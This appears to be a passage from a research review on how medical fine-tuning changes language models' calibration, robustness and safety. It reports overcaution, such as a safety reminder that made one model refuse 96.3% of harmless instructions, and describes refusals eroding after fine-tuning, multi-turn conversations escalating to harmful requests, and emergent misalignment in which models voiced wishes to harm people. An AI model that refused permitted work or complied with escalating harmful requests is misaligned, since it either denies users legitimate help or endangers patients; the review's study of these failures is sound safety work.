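Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and 200 of them fall in the top bin with an average confidence of 0.95. If 160 of those are right, the accuracy in that bin is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The bin holds a fifth of the answers, so it adds 0.03 to the ECE. A doctor who relied on the model's confidence would expect about 10 errors in these 200 answers, but there would be 40.

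A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.60 and got 60% of them right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence couldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Overconfidence can be easy to fix, but it is usually harder to make confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes a milder case of this problem, in which two open models were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by the same number to make its probabilities less extreme, removed most of the calibration error. Even so, withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

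### A general and a medical Llama on jargon

One matched pair of models shows changes in both the threshold and calibration. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In their first test, each model chose among five possible definitions of a medical term from a hospital note. The general model was correct in 76.1% of 1,495 cases and UltraMedical in 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

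In the second test, the models judged whether words in hospital notes were jargon, meaning specialized terms that a layperson would probably not understand. The researchers had labeled half of the 2,990 words as jargon, so guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%. The models differed much more in the kinds of errors they made than in accuracy.

| | Only UltraMedical was wrong | Only the general model was wrong |
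|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 368 | 197 |
| Ordinary words called jargon (false positives) | 367 | 1 |
| Jargon called ordinary (false negatives) | 1 | 196 |
| Mean confidence margin | 3.04 | 1.64 |

UltraMedical wrongly labeled words like "elevated", "consumption" and "vaccination" as jargon. The general model failed to label "dressings" as jargon, though in a surgical note the word means wound coverings. On 563 of the 565 words that only one model got right, UltraMedical answered "jargon" and the general model did not.

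That looks like a lower threshold for calling a word jargon, but UltraMedical also seems to have become worse at telling jargon from ordinary words. Only 196 (35%) of its 563 extra "jargon" answers were right. Keng and Sun describe the general model's errors as roughly balanced between the two kinds, which implies that about 41% of the words it called ordinary were really jargon. Picking 563 of those words at random would therefore have been slightly more accurate than UltraMedical was. A model that had only lowered its threshold would have picked the most jargon-like of those words and done better than random.

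The test's labels weaken this result. Medical experts had originally marked every term as hard for readers with at most a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabeled about a quarter of the terms as ordinary because software found their medical definitions similar to everyday ones. By the experts' original standard, many of UltraMedical's 367 false positives were correct. The relabeling may also explain why both models scored so close to guessing. The shift toward "jargon" is real under either standard, and it persisted when the prompt changed. When Keng and Sun swapped the order of the yes and no options, UltraMedical was still 4.2 points behind, so a preference for the first option can't explain the whole gap.

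The confidence margin is the difference between a model's scores for the two answers. A margin of $m$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$ for the chosen answer, so 1.64 means about 84% and 3.04 about 95%. Each average covers only the words that the model got wrong and the other model got right, so UltraMedical's higher average means it was considerably more confident in its mistakes. For "elevated", its margin was 5.9, a probability above 99%.

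The larger margin may not be a separate problem from the false positives. If training adds a constant to the score for "jargon", the model will produce more false positives and be more confident in them. The definition test is better evidence of overconfidence, because it has no yes or no answer that such a constant could favor. On that test, UltraMedical's high-confidence answers were also less accurate than its confidence implied, while the general model's confidence was closer to its accuracy.

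### The same pair as hallucination detectors

The same two models show a similar shift on another task. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 medical question-answer pairs and had language models judge whether an answer was hallucinated. When UltraMedical flagged an answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the general model. But UltraMedical flagged many more answers, and the published scores imply that it caught about 59% of the hallucinated ones, compared with about 39% for the general model.

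If half of the test answers were hallucinated, UltraMedical wrongly flagged about 31% of the good answers and the general model about 10%, and both had an accuracy of about 64%. A hospital screening chatbot answers before patients read them might well prefer UltraMedical, because the only harm from a wrongly flagged answer is the time someone spends checking it.

In another run, the researchers let the models answer "not sure". UltraMedical did so for about 30% of the questions and the general model for only 2%. The flags that UltraMedical still raised were right less often than when it had to answer every question (49.1% against 56.4%), so it had apparently declined questions where its flags were more likely to be right. The general model's flags became slightly more reliable.

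### Where the change sits inside the model

Keng and Sun also looked for the cause of the shift inside the two models. A model of this size has 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and one block that processes each word separately. That makes 1,056 components. The model's final score for an answer is a sum of their direct contributions,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{1056} w_j\,c_j,$$

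where $c_j$ is the contribution of component $j$ and every weight $w_j$ is normally 1. Researchers can therefore treat each component as a tiny model and measure how accurate it would be alone.

The two models relied on largely the same components. The agreement between their component rankings was 0.72 for the definition test and 0.59 for the jargon test, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Removing a model's 20 highest-ranked components reduced it to guessing on definitions, and removing the components that ranked highest in the other model had almost the same effect. Keng and Sun concluded that medical training had left the knowledge where it was and changed how strongly some components influence the answer.

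They tested this by learning new values for the weights $w_j$ from 1,200 labeled examples, with everything else in the model frozen. UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The new weights corrected 270 false positives and introduced 146 false negatives. Those changes alone would have raised accuracy by about 4 points, so some other answers must have got worse. The gap to the general model narrowed from 5.7 points to 2.7, though the paper's abstract describes it as closed. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by a point, to 57.8%.

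The largest cuts were to one attention head in layer 30 and the processing block of layer 29. UltraMedical had classified "addiction" and "tablet" as jargon by a margin of about 2, and setting the attention head's weight to zero removed that margin. Yet both components were among the most accurate on the definition test, so the part of the model that helped it recognize what a medical term means also pushed it to treat ordinary words in medical notes as specialized.

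The analysis covers only each component's direct effect on the answer, so it would miss a reorganization in which components change what later layers compute. Keng and Sun tried to train their own medical model to control the training data, but it wasn't reliable enough to use. The result therefore comes from one pair of models and could be due to something particular to UltraMedical's training.

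Other model families provide some support for reweighting. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared medical and general versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 while the models processed 100 million tokens of biomedical articles. Within each family, mostly the same internal units were active. Fine-tuning strengthened existing patterns in the attention heads but also added new ones to the processing blocks. "Reweighting" is therefore an incomplete description, though it fits Gekhman and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning changes how a model uses facts more readily than it adds new ones.

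### Overconfidence in other medical models

It is less clear that medical fine-tuning usually makes models overconfident. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four small image-and-text models on 1,179 questions about medical images and had each state its confidence. The ECE was 44.3% for LLaVA-Med, a medical model, and 32.7% and 27.7% for two general models. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest ECE, at 25.6%. In all four models, stated confidence was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56.

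General-purpose models are often overconfident on medical questions even before medical fine-tuning. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports overconfidence in every general-purpose image-and-text model tested, including the larger ones. Among text models, larger ones may be better calibrated. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the calibration error was more than 20% for Llama 3.1-8B and less than 10% for the much larger GPT-4o. Many open medical models are small, so comparing them with large general-purpose models would make medical training look worse for calibration than it is.

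Medical models were better calibrated than general ones in some comparisons. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found this for medical statements that take a single step to judge, although Meditron-7B was overconfident when its confidence was between 0.4 and 0.8. MedGemma was also slightly better calibrated than Gemma on the Spanish residency exam.

When fine-tuning makes a model overconfident, repeated passes through the training set are a likely reason. After several passes, the model can give probabilities close to 1 to the reference answers for its training cases. It then gives similarly high probabilities to its answers about new patients, which are correct less often.

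### Training for better calibration

Developers can also reward accurate probabilities directly. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, did this with hospital notes from 702 intensive care admissions. They cut each patient's record at a random point and asked whether something would happen later in the stay, such as a blood transfusion. The model, an adapter on the 120-billion-weight gpt-oss-120b, answered with a probability $p$ and received the reward

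$$r = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event has a true chance of 60%, a model that always answers 0.60 earns −0.67 on average, and one that answers 0.95 earns −1.23. The best strategy is to report the true chance.

On 500 new questions, training improved both calibration (ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.040) and discrimination (AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.80). Before training, the model's probabilities were no better overall than answering 25% every time, roughly the share of events that occurred. The trained model matched GPT-5. But all the notes came from one hospital, and another language model wrote the questions and decided the answers. The researchers also work for the company whose training tools they used.

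Training a model to state its confidence more accurately can help in medicine even if the training questions are mostly about other subjects. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) took questions from trivia, school mathematics and an academic test that includes health. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each question several times and checked how often its most common answer was right at each level of agreement, then trained it to state that figure as its confidence. On a medical exam set outside its training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.23 to 0.18, and to 0.15 when training also included choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Accuracy stayed about the same. However, the ECE got worse on a test of common misconceptions.

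These methods have limits. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that when models get only about 20% of medical image questions right, their stated confidence contains too little information to separate right answers from wrong ones. Training can also overcorrect. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, a penalty on high confidence kept a model's average confidence at 0.84 while its score for finding clinical features rose from 0.819 to 0.986. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose because it had become underconfident, which is much less dangerous in a clinic than overconfidence.

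### Clean cases and stressed cases

A model may also make new errors when a case is less tidy than an exam question. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) wrote 240 cases, each in a clean and a stressed version. They used six kinds of stress, with 40 cases each: irrelevant detail, everyday wording, contradiction, emotional language, scrambled order and changed demographics. They tested seven models, including the small general-purpose model Qwen3-8B and a version of it fine-tuned on medical dialogues and exam questions.

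In the contradiction cases, the patient's account conflicts with the clinical findings. For example, one patient insists his diabetes is perfectly controlled but wakes up hungry at night and has blurred vision and itchy skin. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of correct answers to clean cases that became wrong under stress.

| | Qwen3-8B | Medically fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: right on the clean case | 33 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
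| Contradiction: right on the stressed case | 26 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Contradiction: right answers that became wrong | 9 of 33 (27.3%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |
| Contradiction: wrong answers that became right | 2 of 7 | 6 of 12 |
| Everyday wording: right answers that became wrong | 8 of 38 (21.1%) | 10 of 34 (29.4%) |
| Changed demographics: pairs with different results | 6 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

The fine-tuned model's 50% flip rate overstates the effect of stress because it leaves out the wrong answers that became right. Counting those, the fine-tuned model had 8 fewer correct answers under stress than on the clean cases, and the original model had 7 fewer. The fine-tuned model was already behind on the clean cases, and it was less consistent. It answered half of the stressed cases correctly whether or not it had been right on the clean version. The original model was much more likely to be right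 under stress if it had been right on the clean case (24 of 33, compared with 2 of 7).

With so few cases, a gap in flip rates this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Shen and colleagues report a P value of 0.00049 for the fine-tuned model's flips, but that value matches a comparison with DeepSeek, a much stronger model. A standard test of the fine-tuned model's 14 flips against its 6 recoveries gives a P value of about 0.12.

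The design has problems too. In the published example of a contradiction, the clean version contains the same conflict in clinical language, so the test partly measures how well a model handles everyday speech. The demographic example changes a 45-year-old male engineer with chest pain into a 68-year-old female cleaner who first complains of itchy feet. A model could treat the two differently without being biased.

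The researchers also scored how well each model extracted the clinical facts from a case. The index multiplies recall (the share of true facts that the model found) by purity (the share of the facts it listed that were true), and divides by the logarithm of the answer's length:

$$\text{MI} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{purity}}{\log_{10}(\text{tokens} + 1)}.$$

After fine-tuning, the score fell from 1.17 to 0.64 when the cases contained irrelevant detail, but rose from 0.05 to 0.27 when they contained emotional language. These numbers are hard to interpret. Recall and purity can't exceed 1, so even a one-token answer could score at most 3.3 by this formula, yet some published scores are above 6. The researchers must have calculated the index in some other way.

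All 240 cases came from clinicians at one institution, and a language model judged the answers, agreeing well with two clinicians on a sample. Given these limits and the small numbers, the study is weak evidence that medical fine-tuning in general makes models fragile, but it is a reason to test fine-tuned models on messy cases.

### MedHallTune and training on false premises

Training can also reduce errors if the cases target a known weakness. In *MedHallTune*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked on image-and-text models that accept false statements about a picture. They had GPT-4o write about a million questions and answers for more than 100,000 medical images. Roughly half the questions contain a false premise, such as pus around a wound when the image shows none, and the reference answer corrects it. The rest are ordinary questions, most with a positive answer.

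Including both false premises and ordinary questions helps distinguish real improvement from a change in how readily a model denies a claim. A model that learned to deny everything would do better on the false premises and worse on the ordinary questions. The table gives clinical accuracy, scored by GPT-4o on a 10-point scale, for the five models that the researchers fine-tuned.

| Model | Ordinary questions, before | Ordinary questions, after | False premises, before | False premises, after |
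|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 6.28 | 6.67 | 5.03 | 5.92 |
| InternVL v1.5 | 6.02 | 6.61 | 4.25 | 5.01 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 6.03 | 6.49 | 4.82 | 4.97 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.95 | 6.56 | 4.21 | 4.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.12 | 6.17 | 4.28 | 5.29 |

Every model improved on both kinds of question, although two of the gains were very small. Training on only one kind worked less well than training on both.

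GPT-4o wrote the training data and also scored the answers, so the models might only have learned to write like it. Three checks make it unlikely that style alone explains the gains. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers instead, LLaVA-Med showed a similar gain on the false premises, from 4.91 to 5.86. Training on a smaller set of 10,000 examples helped about as much when Gemini wrote them as when GPT-4o did. Two medically trained people also ranked answers much as GPT-4o had. However, the test questions came from the same process as the training questions, so the models may have learned to recognize how that process phrases a false premise.

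Results on other medical image tests were mostly positive. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on closed questions in a radiology set rose from 58.8% to 82.5%, but InternVL 2.5 lost about 7 points on each of two tests.

LLaVA-Med's gain depended strongly on the type of false premise. Its score rose from 4.69 to 6.25 when the question mentioned something that wasn't in the image, but only from 5.40 to 5.72 when the question distorted a medical fact. The training seems to have taught the model much more about checking the image before agreeing than about medicine itself. The reduction in errors still matters, because a doctor who asks about a mass that isn't there needs to be corrected.

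### Harmless changes of style and dangerous ones

Fine-tuning nearly always changes how a model writes, and many of the changes have no clinical effect. The model may write "UTI" instead of "bladder infection", or open an answer with "We first considered", as Wu and colleagues' case-report model did. Answers may also get shorter, as they did in a study of postoperative care. These changes can still affect scores. Under Shen and colleagues' formula as printed, a 1,000-token answer scores a third less than a 100-token answer with the same facts.

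A change of wording, including the loss of a warning, matters if it would lead a doctor or patient to do something different. Suppose a patient's kidney function is too poor for nitrofurantoin. The general model writes that the drug "may be suitable, but check her kidney function first", and the fine-tuned model writes "Give nitrofurantoin". A grader who looked only for the name of the drug would score the two answers the same, but the first prompts the doctor to find the kidney result that rules the drug out, while the second could lead to a harmful prescription.

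Keng and Sun have in mind an assistant that summarizes hospital notes for patients. For that use, UltraMedical's many false positives on jargon may do less harm than the general model's misses. If the assistant treats "elevated" as jargon, the patient reads an unnecessary explanation, but if it doesn't explain that "compression" is a treatment for diseased veins, the patient may misunderstand the instructions.

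The most worrying change is that wrong answers are worded confidently, but this also happens without medical fine-tuning. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined how general-purpose models explain scans to patients. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of the answers with the worst accuracy score, including 100% of Grok's and 61.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Each model's stated certainty was at most weakly related to its accuracy. Fine-tuning could make this worse if the reference answers never express doubt, which is a risk with case reports because their writers already know the diagnosis. A developer can check by comparing how often the model hedges before and after training, separately for right and wrong answers. Less hedging makes the model easier to use when it is right, but removes the reader's main reason to check when it is wrong.

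## Refusals and harmful advice after medical fine-tuning

Some people ask medical questions that a system should not simply answer, such as what dose of a drug is lethal. General-purpose models learn to decline these questions during assistant training. Medical fine-tuning can undo some of that learning, even if every case in the training set is harmless.

### How ordinary answers weaken refusals

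During assistant training, developers give a model dangerous requests paired with responses that decline and point to safe help. Curated case sets rarely contain similar examples. The hospital's 5,000 pharmacist cases all contain answers, because a pharmacist who declined a question would have had no case to write up. Supervised fine-tuning makes the reference answers more probable, so on these cases it trains the model only to answer. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, suggest that this is how fine-tuning on clinical question-answering erodes refusals.

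Medical fine-tuning probably weakens refusals most where ordinary medical questions resemble dangerous requests. Suppose a training case asks for the dose of a sedative, and the reference answer opens with a number where the original model would have opened with a warning. The model assigns that opening a low probability, so the loss is high and training changes the weights a lot. A request for a harmful dose uses much of the same vocabulary, and the model becomes more likely to answer it too.

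Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model declines a dangerous dosing question 98% of the time. Its score for declining is 3.9 higher than its score for answering. If training adds 4 to the score for answering any dosing question, the model will decline the dangerous one only 47% of the time. The same change barely affects an ordinary dosing question that the model already answered 99% of the time, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would miss the drop in refusals.

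Fine-tuning on benign data outside medicine has a similar but smaller effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite an earlier report that it raised harmful response rates by about 6.5%.

### MedHarm

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a benchmark that measures how often models answer dangerous medical questions. Language models drafted the questions, and people with medical training removed the weak ones and rewrote the rest. The final set has 1,100 questions, 110 in each of ten categories: poisoning disguised as natural disease, covert poisoning, overdose, lethal drug interactions, suicide and euthanasia, illegal organ harvesting, drug abuse, chemical and biological weapons, drug-assisted sexual assault, and harm to pregnant women or fetuses. About 40% have a professional or forensic framing, so they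 look more like legitimate clinical questions.

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers. It labeled an answer unsafe if the answer contained any unsafe medical content, even hedged, and actionable if the answer gave concrete steps for causing harm. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels matched human labels 91% of the time for safety and 88% for actionability. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-weight models in the Llama 3.1 family.

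| Model | Starting point | Unsafe | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (raw) | none | 59.7% | not stated |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general assistant) | raw model | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| UltraMedical | general assistant | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | general assistant | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| FuseChat-Llama (further training, not medical) | general assistant | 4.5% | 3.5% |
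| Aloe-Beta (medical, with safety examples) | raw model | 23.9% | 19.4% |

The general assistant gave about 18 unsafe answers and UltraMedical about 673, a gap too large to come from chance or errors by the judge. UltraMedical's rate is also very close to that of the raw model, which never had assistant training. On these questions, UltraMedical's training seems to have removed nearly all the refusals that assistant training had added. The two rates could be close partly by coincidence, because a raw model often doesn't answer the question at all.

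Medical fine-tuning doesn't have to cause such a large increase. The second medical model in the table started from the same assistant and reached only 4.8%, about the same as FuseChat, which had no medical focus. Further training of either kind seems to add about 3 points, so most of UltraMedical's increase must come from something specific to its training. One candidate is preference optimization, since Shi and colleagues note that UltraMedical went through several rounds of it. If the preferred answers were usually the fuller ones, this stage would also have discouraged refusals. MedHarm can't test this because it compares finished models, which differ in many ways besides their preference data.

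Li and colleagues also argue that medical fine-tuning makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on. UltraMedical gave a far larger number of actionable answers than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant from Alibaba, but about 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers were actionable, compared with 90% of Qwen's. These totals show that UltraMedical refuses less often, not that each of its unsafe answers is more dangerous.

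Failure rates differed across categories. In the organ harvesting category, which includes questions about anesthesia, the unsafe rate was 11.8% for the Llama assistant and 92.7% for UltraMedical. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlapping vocabulary in harmful requests and ordinary anesthesiology teaching. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no medical fine-tuning, had an unsafe rate of 72.7% in the same category, so some general assistants have this weakness too.

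The overall unsafe rate among general models was 0.2% for GPT-5.3, 4.1% for GPT-5.5, 20.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A less safe starting model has fewer refusals for fine-tuning to remove, and the resulting medical model may be unsafe even if fine-tuning did no damage.

### Aloe-Beta and its starting point

Li and colleagues describe Aloe-Beta as the one model whose fine-tuning improved safety, because its unsafe rate fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. Its developers had included safety-focused medical examples in the training data. But they started from the raw Llama model, which had no learned refusals to lose, and almost any competent assistant training would lower that model's rate. Meta's own training lowered it to 1.6%, so Aloe-Beta is about 15 times as likely as Meta's finished model to give an unsafe answer.

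The Qwen version of Aloe-Beta had a slightly higher unsafe rate than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 22.6% against 20.7%. The difference is about 21 questions and could be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that the safety examples helped. JSL-Med, a medical model built on the base Llama 3 model without explicit safety constraints, had an unsafe rate of 62.7%, about 10 points worse than its starting point. Aloe-Beta, which was trained with safety examples, improved by 36 points. But the two models differ in much more than their safety examples, so it isn't clear how much of Aloe-Beta's improvement the examples explain. Neither case shows whether safety examples would preserve the refusals a model already has, which is the problem a hospital faces when it fine-tunes a finished assistant.

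### Longer conversations in Japanese

MedHarm tests each question once, but a determined user can keep trying. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. The conversations usually begin with a harmless question and become harmful over three turns. Two language models scored each answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the scores.

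The test includes two matched pairs, each made up of a medical model and the general-purpose model it was built from. II-Medical-8B scored 4.50 and Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, while II-Medical-32B scored 4.85 and Qwen3-32B scored 6.40. Three people scored 327 of the answers from all models, and their scores differed from the automatic ones by 1.51 points on average. That is about as large as the differences within the pairs, but each model's score averages more than 7,000 answers, so random scoring errors should mostly cancel out, though a consistent bias against the style of medical models would remain.

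Both medical models come from the same developer and probably had similar training, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Still, the larger drop at 32 billion weights means small size can't explain the problem. The use of Japanese can't explain it either, because the two II-Medical models got through all three turns without a seriously harmful answer in 15% and 17% of the Japanese conversations, but in only 8% of the English ones.

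Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models that decline a direct request may therefore still comply later, which single-question benchmarks would miss. The medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that changed half of its correct answers when contradicted had a related weakness, though that test did not try to elicit harmful advice.

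### Instructions to a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto found that medical fine-tuning had no consistent effect on the violation rate, which is the share of responses that broke at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. They asked 72 models to control a simulated robot in a patient room, and gave each one 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as privacy violations, delayed emergency response and unauthorized changes to medical devices. GPT-5.4 checked each response for violations.

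The 72 models included 14 medical models with a general-purpose counterpart. The medical version had a lower violation rate in 7 of the 14 pairs, and the medical models' rates were 3.4 points lower on average (P = 0.451). The difference was not statistically significant, but 14 pairs from six families of medical models are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had higher violation rates than their counterparts. MedGemma's rate was higher at 4 billion weights and lower at 27 billion.

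In the robot test, UltraMedical was consistently safer than its counterparts, the opposite of the MedHarm result. One reason may be that the Llama assistant refused nearly everything in MedHarm, so its safety had more room to decline, while every Llama model in the robot test had a violation rate above 60%. The robot test also requires commands in a fixed format, and medical models often ignore formatting instructions. If UltraMedical replied in prose without issuing a command, the judge may have found fewer violations. The researchers checked for refusals of harmless instructions, but a confused reply wouldn't count as one. This explanation is speculative, and the published results can't confirm it.

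Aloe's developers trained it to handle dangerous medical questions, but it was less safe than its counterparts when controlling a robot. This weakens the case for training on safety examples as a general fix. Refusals learned from conversations may not carry over to a system that takes actions.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest remedy is to put the missing behavior into the training set. A developer collects risky questions, writes answers that avoid the danger while still helping the person, and mixes them with the ordinary cases. The mix needs some care, since a model that sees too many refusals may decline reasonable questions. (Declining a question because it falls outside a system's scope is a separate skill, which a study of postoperative care tested.)

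Shi and colleagues carried out this approach on HealthCareMagic-100k, the set of online consultations in which GPT-5.6 Sol rated most replies as insufficiently safe. They divided the set into three parts:

- **Reviewed safe examples (25,000).** GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the replies, and five clinicians reviewed them in three rounds, sending faulty ones back or correcting them by hand.
- **Candidates (25,000).** GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 20,000 replies that no clinician reviewed. The other 5,000 were original replies with a high risk score.
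- **Unscreened consultations (50,000).** The researchers left these as they were.

They then trained the model on a mixture, with a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 as the weight of the safety data:

$$L=\rho\,L_{\text{safety}} + (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{safety}}$ is the average supervised loss on the safety data, which consist of the reviewed examples and the best candidates. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the average loss on the unscreened set. At $\rho = 0.5$, half of the training examples come from the safety data on average.

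### Selecting data with a safety objective

Clinicians can't review every example in a large set, so Shi and colleagues used the reviewed examples to choose among the candidates automatically. Their method solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to train a model on the candidates, with a weight $\sigma_j$ for each. The outer problem is to find the weights that make the trained model best at predicting the safe answers:

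$$\min_{\sigma}\ S(\theta_{\sigma}), \qquad \theta_{\sigma}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ C(\theta,\sigma), \qquad C(\theta,\sigma)=\frac{\sigma_1\ell_1(\theta)+\cdots+\sigma_N\ell_N(\theta)}{N}.$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $S(\theta)$ is its average loss on the safe examples, and $\ell_j(\theta)$ is its loss on candidate $j$ of $N$. $C$ is the weighted average loss on the candidates, and the weights $\sigma_j$ always average 1. If a candidate teaches the model to give reckless advice, giving it a high weight makes the safe answers less probable and raises the outer loss.

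Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change in the weights. Shi and colleagues instead assume that a large model could fit the weighted candidates almost perfectly, which lets them combine the two problems into one:

$$\min_{\theta,\sigma}\ (1-\gamma)\,S(\theta) + \gamma\,C(\theta,\sigma) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\log p_j.$$

The researchers set the constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and $p_j=\sigma_j/N$ is candidate $j$'s share of the total weight. The last term is smallest when all the weights are equal. It stops a few candidates from getting most of the total weight, which would leave the others with weights near zero and no reliable ranking. In a test on non-medical data, SEAL, an earlier method without this term, gave 42% of the total weight to 5% of the examples. With the term, that share was 13%.

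The procedure then has four steps:

1. Take one safe example and one candidate, and adjust the model to make both answers more probable. The safe example dominates, because $\gamma$ was never higher than 0.06.
2. Lower the candidate's weight if its loss is high, meaning that the current model finds its answer improbable.
3. After three passes, rank the candidates by weight and keep the top 80%.
4. Discard this model, and fine-tune the original assistant on the selected data.

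For a fixed model, the formula makes the best weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \ell_j/\lambda}$, so the method ranks candidates by how predictable their answers are to a model trained mostly on safe answers. This could favor style as well as safety. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the safe examples and 20,000 of the candidates, while the 5,000 dangerous candidates were original replies from the website. A selector based only on GPT-5.6 Sol's writing style could separate the two groups, and the top 80% of the pool is exactly 20,000 examples. Real case sets would not have such a clear difference in style between safe and dangerous answers.

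The table shows the results for two small general-purpose assistants. The health score is the HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4. The safe rate is the share of 466 risky patient questions whose answers were rated safe.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: health score | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate | Qwen3-8B: health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 15.1 | 57.3% | 30.8 | 79.8% |
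| 20,000 candidates at random | 14.6 | 62.9% | 31.2 | 81.8% |
| 20,000 chosen by SEAL | 18.9 | 64.7% | 31.3 | 82.6% |
| 20,000 chosen by the new method | 19.0 | 69.3% | 31.8 | 85.6% |
| Unscreened data only ($\rho = 0$) | 19.9 | 38.0% | 33.5 | 69.7% |
| Half unscreened, half safety data ($\rho = 0.5$) | 21.3 | 55.6% | 34.2 | 78.5% |
| Safety data only ($\rho = 1$) | 19.8 | 74.7% | 33.0 | 86.3% |

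The new method's safe rate was higher than SEAL's by 4.6 points on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen, or about 22 and 14 questions. These leads could be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run. Dropping a fifth of the candidates at random raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points, more than the new method's lead over SEAL. The new method's 12-point gain over training on all the candidates is more convincing.

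The mixing results are stronger. Replacing unscreened data with safety data nearly doubled Llama's safe rate, and its health score never moved by more than 1.5 points. In these results, the loss of medical ability is small, although the researchers describe a trade-off between safety and medical ability beyond $\rho = 0.5$. Clinicians checked 480 of the safety ratings and agreed with 88.8% of them.

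The most important missing figures are the two models' scores before fine-tuning. Without them, we can't tell whether the safety data preserved the original refusals or only reduced their loss. The health scores may also have fallen during training, since short replies from a consultation website could have taught both models to leave things out.

### Filters and reminders

A hospital can also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and filter the requests sent to it. Li and colleagues did this with OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model with an unsafe rate of 61.8%. Llama Guard, a small model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, cut the rate to 0.1%. It also blocked 7.4% of ordinary MedQA questions (6.4% elsewhere in the paper). Blocked users got a standard refusal with no guidance, which is a poor response to someone who mentions suicide. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 0.2% of the ordinary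 questions but caught only 46% of the dangerous ones.

Reminding the model to behave responsibly is easy but does little to make it safer. Nakao and Takemoto added such a reminder to the prompts of the 17 least safe models in the robot test, and the average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

### Bad medical advice and behavior outside medicine

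Models lose refusals because the training data lacks examples of them. Wrong answers in the data can cause a different problem, called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first reported it in 2025, when GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure computer code began producing statements about wanting to harm people. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced the effect with three sets of bad advice, one of them medical. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that even models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

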